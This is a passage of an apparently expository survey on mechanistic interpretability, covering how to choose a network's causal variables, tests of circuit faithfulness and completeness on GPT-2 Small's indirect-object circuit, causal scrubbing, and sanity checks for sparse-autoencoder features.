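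Most people would still say that the positions are the real variables. One reason Spirtes considers is that the particles are in different places, so nobody could reliably change u alone without coordinating two distant events at the same instant. He doesn't think this helps much in the sciences that need help, because inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate places. It doesn't help much with two directions in one layer of a network either, because they share the same neurons, and a researcher's software can set a mixture of neurons as easily as a single one.

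Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended the result to linear models in general and explored whether the ability to intervene, or a preference for simpler causal systems, could narrow the choice. The title alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Whether green or grue seems contrived depends on which one a person starts with. Simplicity does not favour either description of the two particles, but it sometimes favours one description of a system. In another of Spirtes's examples, one variable causes a second, but when he rewrites the pair as mixtures, each mixture depends on the other.

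Woodward (2015) defends several criteria for choosing variables. For example, it should be possible to set each variable independently of the rest, and setting it to a given value should have the same effects however someone does it. Total cholesterol fails the second test because it adds together a kind that causes heart attacks and a kind that prevents them. These criteria give good reasons to reject a careless average over neurons. But the B's and the D's pass both tests, since an experimenter can set either pair to any of its four combinations, each with a definite effect. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, focuses instead on the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Those limits explain why economists use the variables they do, but interpretability researchers can measure nearly everything in a network.

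Another response is to accept that causation depends on the choice of variables. Woodward originally defined causation relative to a set of variables, but later dropped this condition from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the original version. If that is right, the claim "this direction causes the model to refuse" is incomplete until its author lists the other variables.

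Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, start from actions rather than variables. The investigator declares some actions elementary, and the causal structure is the one in which each elementary action changes a single mechanism. In their example, an urn holds red and blue balls, and the elementary actions are exchanging a ball of one color for one of the other and adding or removing red balls. Adding a red ball changes only the number of reds, while an exchange changes both numbers, so on their definition the number of blues causes the number of reds. If adding and removing blue balls were elementary instead, the direction would reverse.

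Opening up a system may not reveal what its parts are. Someone who opens an electrical device can trace which knob connects to which voltage. But a mechanism of arms and hinges can be described equally well by several sets of angles and positions, and seeing it clearly doesn't determine which of them a knob controls. A neural network is more like the hinged mechanism. Researchers can write any values into any layer, so none of the actions available to them stands out as elementary.

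Freedom to choose what counts as an intervention can make a causal claim impossible to refute. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives the example of Sofia, who is sure that A causes B, and Omar, who tests this by setting B. When A also changes, Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A too, and she accepts his experiment only once the result matches her prediction. The paper proves that under this policy, every model that fits the passive observations also passes every interventional test. An interpretability researcher follows the same policy when they dismiss a failed patch because it must have disturbed some other component. Researchers can avoid this by writing down before the experiment which changes to the activations count as setting each variable, and what stays fixed when they do so.

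### Clusters and interfaces

One proposal is to look for the boundaries between components in the system itself. Herbert Simon illustrated near-decomposability with a building in which heat spreads quickly within rooms and slowly between them, so over a few hours each room's temperature can be studied almost in isolation. The philosopher John Haugeland focused more on the boundaries, arguing that components meet at *interfaces*, points of contact where the interaction is well defined, reliable and relatively simple.

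This gives the best reason so far for preferring the B's. In the first circuit, the first pair of inputs affects everything else only through B₁, a single yes-or-no value. In the second, D₂ depends on all four inputs, so the first pair has no comparably narrow route to the answer. But the bottleneck is a property of the task as well as of the circuit. A lookup table that stored the answers to all sixteen possible inputs would compute the same function, and no entry in the table plays the role of B₁. So showing that a system's behaviour could be produced through a narrow interface doesn't show that the system has one.

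Trained transformers are also poor candidates for Simon's test. Each layer runs once for each token, so there is no contrast between fast and slow interactions. A checker has to use the sizes of weights or effects instead, but these depend on the choice of axes, since rotating a layer's axes can turn a few strong connections into many weak ones. Every head and MLP also adds to the same residual stream, which all later layers can read.

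William Wimsatt's work on complexity suggests a way to guard against an arbitrary measure. Dividing a piece of granite by chemistry, density or conductivity gives roughly the same boundaries each time, but in a fruit fly the boundaries between organs, cell types and chemical processes don't line up. A checker could cluster a network's parts by their weights, by which of them are active together, and by the effects of ablating them. If the resulting boundaries agreed, that would be evidence for them, provided that the agreement didn't come from using the same choice of axes in all three methods.

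### The architecture's own units

A simpler answer is that the parts are the units the designers put there. There is a good mathematical argument for this in the case of neurons inside an MLP. The residual stream can be rotated arbitrarily, but the only invertible linear changes of axes that give the same result before or after a ReLU are those that reorder the neurons or multiply each one by a positive number. A researcher can still describe the layer in terms of mixtures of neurons, but the equation for each mixture is more complicated. So the layer's equations are simplest when written in terms of neurons, whatever the researcher hopes to explain. The small agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found suggests that this matters in practice.

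The argument doesn't extend to the residual stream or to the values that an attention head copies, because no such function acts on their coordinates. Even in an MLP, a neuron can have the simplest equation for one step without doing distinct work in a whole behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, stress that we should explain the organisation that training produces, which may not follow the units that programmers specified. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, quotes Kathleen Creel's doubt that a map of subcomponents is of much use when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers can look for larger units, such as circuits and patterns of activation. That is reasonable, but it means abandoning the argument from the equations, which applied only to neurons.

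### Parts for a purpose

Carl Craver argued in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009) that deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins unavoidably involves human perspective and convention. This fits the fact that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. Suppressing one direction may be enough to stop a model from giving a certain answer, but predicting how it will handle unfamiliar questions may require a finer account.

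Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar view of neural networks and reject what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. One of their examples is *feature splitting*, in which the number and fineness of an SAE's features depend on the researcher's choices. Researchers often treat this as a defect because they expect a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given aim.

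This is convincing when one description is a finer version of the other. A feature for dogs and a set of features for breeds could both be correct, just as a neuron and its ion channels are both real. But the B's and D's are equally detailed and explain the same behaviour, so neither is a finer version of the other, and two people with identical aims could still disagree about them.

Franklin-Hall criticises mechanists for lacking a *carving standard*, a rule that separates proper parts from arbitrary ones, and her criticism applies here. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall 2016) makes a related complaint about Woodward's theory of causal explanation. Without effective constraints on variables, she argues, the theory either cannot prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours them too much. A mechanist might answer that biologists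 identified hearts and nerve cells without any general standard, but a trained network has no comparable set of agreed parts.

Geiger and colleagues offer part of a standard. They accept that the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm, even though the required interventions are complicated. (With no limit on translations, almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.) But they hold that a good *explanation* should also predict what the system will do with new inputs and after further learning. If a child who compares shapes and faces really has something like B₂, which registers sameness in general, then the child should cope when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, by feeding the arrows into the same comparison.

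Such a test could distinguish the two circuits, even though no intervention on the finished system can. Suppose training teaches the system to recognise matches among a new kind of shape in the first pair. In the first circuit, only the function for B₁ has to change, and the final answer changes with it. In the second, D₁ and D₂ are each computed directly from the inputs, so both functions have to change. If training a real network to classify the new shapes immediately improved its final answers too, that would favour the B's. The changes that learning makes could also help specify what counts as an elementary action in Janzing and Garrido Mejia's sense. But one round of training can alter many weights at once, and a change that is simple in one set of variables may come from the training method rather than from the network's organisation.

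### Whether trained networks have parts to find

These proposals assume that a trained network has a useful division into parts. Rabiza describes the mechanistic strategy as three steps: *decomposition* into parts and operations, *localisation* of each operation in a part, and *recomposition*, or building a model from the parts to see whether it works. Kästner and Crook defend the same strategy. Their main example is a study of the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Cammarata, Olah and colleagues traced how curve-detecting neurons get their input from earlier neurons that detect lines and simpler patterns. They varied the fill and colour of artificial images to rule out the possibility that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects. One of them then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained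 ones.

A few sentences were enough to rebuild the circuit, which is impressive because it involves more than 50,000 weights. Kästner and Crook consider the reconstruction a severe test, meaning one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The reconstruction shows that the proposed organisation is sufficient for the responses. But it is weaker evidence that the trained network has no other organisation, because two different designs can respond alike, as the B and D circuits do.

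Stein (2026) takes the opposite view in a conference abstract, *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* Stein argues that systems with a sufficiently complex structure resist decomposition, and that there is empirical evidence that neural networks are such systems. Stein concludes that central examples of interpretability research don't provide mechanistic explanations. The abstract reports case studies but doesn't name them, so it's hard to tell whether the argument applies to the curve detectors.

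Kästner and Crook anticipate the objection. They grant that functions may not line up with neurons or layers, but they regard decomposability as a matter of degree that can be measured only by seriously trying to decompose a network. This seems the better framing. Gao and colleagues' circuits were much smaller in their sparse transformer than in an ordinary one, which suggests that networks differ a good deal in how easily they can be decomposed. Behaviours within one network could differ too. It could have a simple circuit for closing quotation marks and nothing similar for writing a persuasive letter. If so, early successes with simple behaviours are a poor guide to the rest, and Stein could be right about many behaviours while the mechanists are right about others.

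### Treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that researchers stop settling the kind of part in advance. They compare interpretability with neuroscience, which moved from single cells to populations of cells and then to patterns of activity over time, and they draw out five principles and a preliminary one:

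- *Measurement* (P0): every inference depends on how the researcher measured. Activation patching, for example, can give different results with a different way of corrupting the input or scoring the output.
- *Object* (P1): whether the explanation should be about neurons, features, circuits or populations is itself an empirical hypothesis.
- *Use* (P2): information that a researcher can decode from a network may play no part in its computation.
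- *Role* (P3): showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a zebra finch's singing, but finches with permanent damage there recover, so the first result partly reflects the shock to other regions.
- *Organisation* (P4): roles don't determine how the parts depend on one another. When experimenters silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. The two halves are therefore partly redundant, and each can restore the other.
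- *Invariance* (P5): researchers should find out what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and then reconsider the object they started with.

Hu and colleagues recommend testing the choice of object by looking at neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a neuron that responds selectively to a task variable should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without it, as it does in the prefrontal cortex. Those who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

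Interventions can show that a proposed part is too small or too large, but they can't distinguish between two complete descriptions that are translations of each other, because both predict the same result for every intervention. Treating the parts as a hypothesis is therefore worthwhile only if the hypothesis makes a claim that translation would not preserve, such as which units are enough by themselves to produce a behavior, or what will happen after retraining or in another network.

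Invariance is a claim about solutions to a task in general. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed, and other work in which separately trained SAEs found different features within the same subspaces. In both cases the more abstract description was more stable. A checker could look for invariance in the AND example by training many small networks on the task. Some might have only one hidden unit, which holds the total of the two inputs and keeps no separate record of the first. The total would then appear in more networks than h₁, and would look like the better candidate for a component. But a network that does keep its inputs separate may have parts that the others lack.

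## Testing a circuit by removing and swapping activations

Once someone has named the parts of a circuit, interventions can show whether those parts are enough to produce the behaviour and whether the network needs them. Researchers have tried more of these tests on one circuit in GPT-2 Small than on any other circuit. GPT-2 Small is an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called *indirect object identification*.

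Their circuit contains 26 heads and works in three main steps. *Duplicate token heads* detect that John has already appeared. *S-inhibition heads* (S is for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to John. *Name mover heads* then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes two heads that make the right answer less likely.

### Fixing the task and the ablation

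The tester first chooses the inputs and a metric. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, before turning the scores into probabilities. Their metric was the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't affect this metric, so the circuit only has to explain the choice between the two names.

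The tester then chooses a value to replace the part's activation. *Zero ablation* uses zero, which removes even the constant amounts that later layers rely on, and Wang and colleagues found its results noisy. *Mean ablation* uses the activation's average over a reference set of inputs, which removes what varies across that set and keeps what is constant. *Resample ablation* uses the part's activation on another input.

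The choice of sentences to average over also matters. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging activations over those sentences would preserve that information. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template, which removed the information about duplication but preserved the grammar.

### Running the circuit alone, and the network without it

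Let F(C) be the average metric when everything outside circuit C is ablated, F(M) the metric for the whole network, and F(∅) the metric when everything is ablated. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit alone matches the network. Arora and colleagues use a common normalised version:

faithfulness(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the circuit alone 3.1, and the fully ablated network 0.1. Faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.1)/(3.5 − 0.1) = 3.0/3.4, or about 0.88.

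The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another. A score of 3.48 is also poor, because it means the parts left out of the circuit normally suppress the answer.

Wang and colleagues used the plain difference |F(M) − F(C)|. It was 0.46, or 13% of F(M), which was 3.56, so people usually describe the circuit as 87% faithful.

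Next, the tester ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. Arora and colleagues put the result through the same formula and call it *completeness*. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Wang and colleagues have a stricter definition. For every subset K of the circuit, they require

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the network without K. In other words, the circuit and the network must respond alike to the same damage.

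The last requirement, *minimality*, is that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For each part v there must be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. This means that v must make a difference at least once K is gone.

These formulas test sets of parts. To test the connections between parts, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which changes what one head sends to chosen targets and leaves its other effects alone. When they patched only the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary. They separately tested whether the name movers' weights copy names in general. The right name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

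### Parts that cover for one another

A test of minimality has to allow other parts to be removed too, because parts can be redundant. In a network whose output is min(1, h₁ + h₂), with both units at 1, setting one unit to 0 changes the output only if the other has also been set to 0.

| Units removed | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| h₁ | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Ablating one unit at a time makes both units look unimportant. A circuit containing only h₁ is perfectly faithful, because h₁ alone gives the right output. But it fails the completeness test, because removing h₁ leaves the circuit empty with an output of 0, while the rest of the network still outputs 1. The pair passes all three tests, since each unit becomes necessary once the other is removed.

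Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ablated all the name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these *backup name mover heads* to the circuit, though only four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

The backup heads change what they do when the name movers are removed. A tester can prevent this by holding the other heads at their original values, and so measure what the name movers contribute directly. This doesn't work in the two-unit example, where h₂ does the same thing whether or not h₁ is present, and the cap on the output hides the loss of h₁. Holding h₂ at 1 would not show the effect of h₁, so the tester has to remove both units.

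Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later attention layers compensated for ablated ones even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single heads across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, varied between prompts, and sometimes overshot. A small effect from ablating one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little.

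Redundancy also makes completeness hard to establish, because a circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Removing random subsets, or whole classes of heads, affected Wang and colleagues' circuit and the full model similarly. But when they built the set of removed heads, K, one head at a time to maximize the gap between the circuit and the model, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something important. A cruder circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, but the completeness test distinguished the two.

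### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far show which parts matter, but a circuit can pass them even if the description of what its parts do is wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests the description too. A researcher writes the explanation as a small graph of calculations and specifies which part of the network performs each one. The method then makes every swap of activations that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

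Suppose a network has to judge whether either of the first two of three numbers is greater than 3. According to the proposed explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part that the explanation treats as relevant, draw another input on which that part's calculation has the same result. For A this could be (8, 0, 4), since 8 is also greater than 3.
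3. For irrelevant parts such as C, use activations from any random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each relevant part. A should depend only on the first number, so the other numbers that reach A can come from random inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, repeat many times, and compare the average performance with the network's normal performance.

The method can refute a claim that something is irrelevant when the network uses it, or a wrong account of what a part represents. For example, suppose someone claims that g₁ in the rotated AND network stores the first input. If that were true, replacing the value of g₁ on (1, 1) with its value on (1, 0) would not change the answer, because the first input is 1 in both cases. But this swap changes the answer to "no", so the claim is false.

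Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. A broad version of their explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed version recovered 72%, so some of the details were wrong or incomplete. They also tested the textbook account of *induction heads* in a two-layer model, which says that these heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. That account recovered 35% of performance. This rose to 86% after they revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes for information.

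Some false explanations pass scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a part detects. An explanation's omissions can also offset each other. If it leaves out a mechanism that normally suppresses the right answer, scrubbing that mechanism improves performance, which can hide the loss from another omission. A vague explanation permits few swaps, so it is unlikely to fail the test.

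Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later said that it had given mediocre results for the indirect-object circuit and had influenced few other researchers, partly because it makes explanations look bad. The experience helped persuade him and his colleagues to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. In 2025, Gao and colleagues were inspired by causal scrubbing but validated their circuits with mean ablation, which they acknowledge falls short of the full test.

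### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that any ablation test involves: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or connections, what values to substitute, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

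They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the median score from below 100% to well above it. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Results ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination of methods. Even under one method, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

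The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, so their 87% doesn't show how badly the circuit fits some individual sentences.

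The same sensitivity affects the search for circuits. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted a name, restored one head at a time to its original activation, and counted a head as important if its effect stood out. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name mover heads, while corrupting the first mentions of both names revealed all three with nearly every variant of the method. The heads identified also differed depending on whether a name was corrupted with random noise or swapped for another name. Zhang and Nanda argue that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't.

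They also found that probability is a poor metric for detecting heads that oppose the right answer. After a name swap, the right name's average probability was only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. For this reason, using probability failed to detect one of the two harmful heads, while using the logit difference detected both. They recommend name swaps and logit differences.

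Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved much of Llama-3B's accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* attributes this to the zeroed heads being redundant or interfering. A high faithfulness score under zero ablation therefore needs to be backed by a large drop in accuracy when the circuit itself is removed.

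Miller and colleagues point out that some of these disagreements arise because the tests require different things of a circuit. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it, while mean ablation leaves it in place, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Either task is reasonable to explain, provided the researcher says which one the circuit is for. But this difference doesn't excuse every discrepancy, since the order of averaging has nothing to do with what the model is computing.

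### Comparing a circuit with other subnetworks

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other subnetworks would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the inputs, and the model should outscore the circuit on the rest.
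- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. But it was more faithful than random subnetworks 90% as large as the whole model, and removing it did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. So the circuit is far from arbitrary, but it isn't a clean, self-contained mechanism.

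The minimality failure is the least worrying. Shi and colleagues remove a connection while leaving the rest of the circuit in place, so a connection that matters only as a backup looks unnecessary. That connection would stay in the circuit under Wang and colleagues' definition.

Random subnetworks are a weak comparison, however, because a part can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and identifying indirect objects, in five models. For most tasks, ablating a circuit made of heads and MLP blocks did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. But with their main search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared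 17 parts, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. Like the heartbeat in Craver's example, these shared parts may support every task without explaining any particular one.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they were inconsistent across examples. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any single example, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Neuron circuits were not specific on the indirect-object task, where removing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. Preliminary results for SAE features in one model resembled those for neurons. Switching from zero to mean ablation did not change the main conclusions, so this problem seems to come more from the choice of parts than from the choice of ablation.

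Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that many tests of circuits made of connections keep every outgoing connection from a selected part, including those that the search rejected. In models that had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Miller and colleagues, however, had found that keeping only the selected connections gave higher scores for the indirect-object circuit, so researchers cannot correct for the difference by assuming that it always goes in one direction. If the claim is about connections, the test should keep only those connections. Makou and colleagues also found that repeated searches returned different circuits that worked equally well.

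Later work has narrowed the range of inputs that the indirect-object circuit explains well. Makou and colleagues cite a study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs, and another by Franco and others in which circuits for individual prompts fell into families. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested automatically found circuits on variants of the task. A circuit found on two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences. Since it hardly worked on the sentences used to find it, these scores are mainly evidence against the search method.

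The roles of the main heads have held up better than the claim that the circuit is complete. Zhang and Nanda's different methods picked out only heads that Wang and colleagues had already included, with one exception in the direction of a head's effect under noise. Wang and colleagues' account also predicted a failure. If the model finds the answer by rejecting duplicated names, mentioning Mary, the correct answer, twice should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have found this failure without the circuit, but the prediction did hold for sentences outside the original set.

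### What passing depends on

If a circuit passes these tests, its parts are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour on the chosen inputs, given the values the tester chose to replace everything removed. The result also depends on how the network is divided into components. In the AND network, a circuit made of hidden units needs both h₁ and h₂, since replacing either with its average makes some answers wrong. But g₁ is a perfect circuit by itself, because the output doesn't depend on g₂. Both accounts also pass causal scrubbing, as long as g₁ is described as holding the total.

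Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers often don't explicitly define the causal units behind the mechanisms they describe. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to infer a particular mechanism from test results. They list three assumptions for activation patching: that the chosen parts cover every causal route, that patching doesn't activate dormant routes, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. The backup name movers violate the second assumption. The AND network shows that a fourth is needed, namely that the candidate parts are the network's components, and ablating those same parts cannot test it.

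## Testing whether sparse-autoencoder features are parts of the network

SAE features are candidate parts too, and experiments have to show whether the network uses them.

### What SAE training optimises

An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths f for an activation vector x, and its decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f),

averaged over activations from a large body of text. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A *TopK* SAE has no penalty and instead keeps only the k strongest features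 on each input.

This formula does not depend on what the network does with x. Changing the AND network's constant from −1.5 to −0.5 turns it into an OR network but leaves its hidden activations the same, so the same training run would produce the same dictionary for both. Even if the output did not depend on h₂, the SAE would still have to describe h₂. A low loss therefore shows that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but it is not evidence that the network computes with the dictionary's features.

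The sparsity penalty can also favour features that merely combine others. Suppose an SAE has one feature along h₁ and another along h₂, and its constant is zero. On the input (1, 1), both features have strength 1, so the penalty is 2. If the SAE also has a third feature along the diagonal, it can reconstruct the same point with that feature alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the loss without any change in the network. The feature along h₁ is now active on (1, 0) but inactive on (1, 1), even though the first input value is 1 in both cases.

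*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe any coloured shape with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, so only one needs to be active at a time. Training a large dictionary therefore favours a "blue square" feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

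The right amount of sparsity isn't obvious either. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as λ varies, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice of λ.

### Running the network on reconstructed activations

The most basic test replaces a layer's activations with their reconstructions and lets everything downstream recompute. A common score is the share of the network's performance that this preserves:

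loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the network's normal prediction loss, L₁ is its loss when it runs on the reconstructions, and L₀ is its loss when the activations are all zero. Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE for GPT-2 Small had 768 features and recovered 91.5%, while their largest had 98,304 and recovered 98.0%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that the missing 2% could still matter. With mean ablation as the baseline instead of zeroing, the same two SAEs recovered 87.6% and 97.0%.

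Part of the leftover error, x − x̂, consists of things that the dictionary leaves out. An SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that the 768-feature SAE lacked. The smaller SAE's squared error averaged 3.29 where that feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 657 features that had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. A checker can add the error back when testing a feature, which keeps the network's behaviour intact, but the error then counts as an unexplained part of the network.

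Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When every direction was equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

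### Changing features

If a feature is a component and its label is right, changing it should change only the behaviour the label predicts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this for sets of features with the RAVEL benchmark. The tester takes the model's activations on the word "Paris", replaces some feature strengths with those from "Tokyo", and lets the model continue. If the aim is to change the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and at preserving everything else.

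Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with SAEs whose directions they fixed at random values, so that the decoder could learn nothing about the network. The ordinary SAEs had editing scores of about 0.72 to 0.74, and the random ones 0.57 to 0.62. In another version, training could move each direction only if its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). These SAEs did as well as the ordinary ones, and reached 0.78 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that editing scores cannot distinguish learned features from random ones.

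That conclusion is too strong for the version with limited movement. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 that is typical of two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space, so these SAEs could still learn a great deal. The SAEs with fixed random directions are a better baseline, and the ordinary SAEs beat them by at least 0.1.

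Still, 0.6 is a high score for random directions. One likely reason is that RAVEL trains a mask to choose which features to swap, and a dictionary of 73,728 directions has many combinations that could work. A good score therefore shows that swapping some set of features can produce the edit. To test one feature's label, the checker has to change that feature alone, within its normal range.

### Checking labels on new text

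Researchers usually label features automatically. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. Another model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for those that had to stay near random directions.

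A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages makes labels look more precise than they are. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of passages and its label is right 90% of the time, both when the feature is active and when it isn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the label would fit 9 of the 10 that activate the feature and 99 of the 990 that don't. Only about one in twelve of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

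A label can also be accurate without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They scored labels by marking tokens in a passage and asking a language model whether the marks fitted the label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random starting vector.

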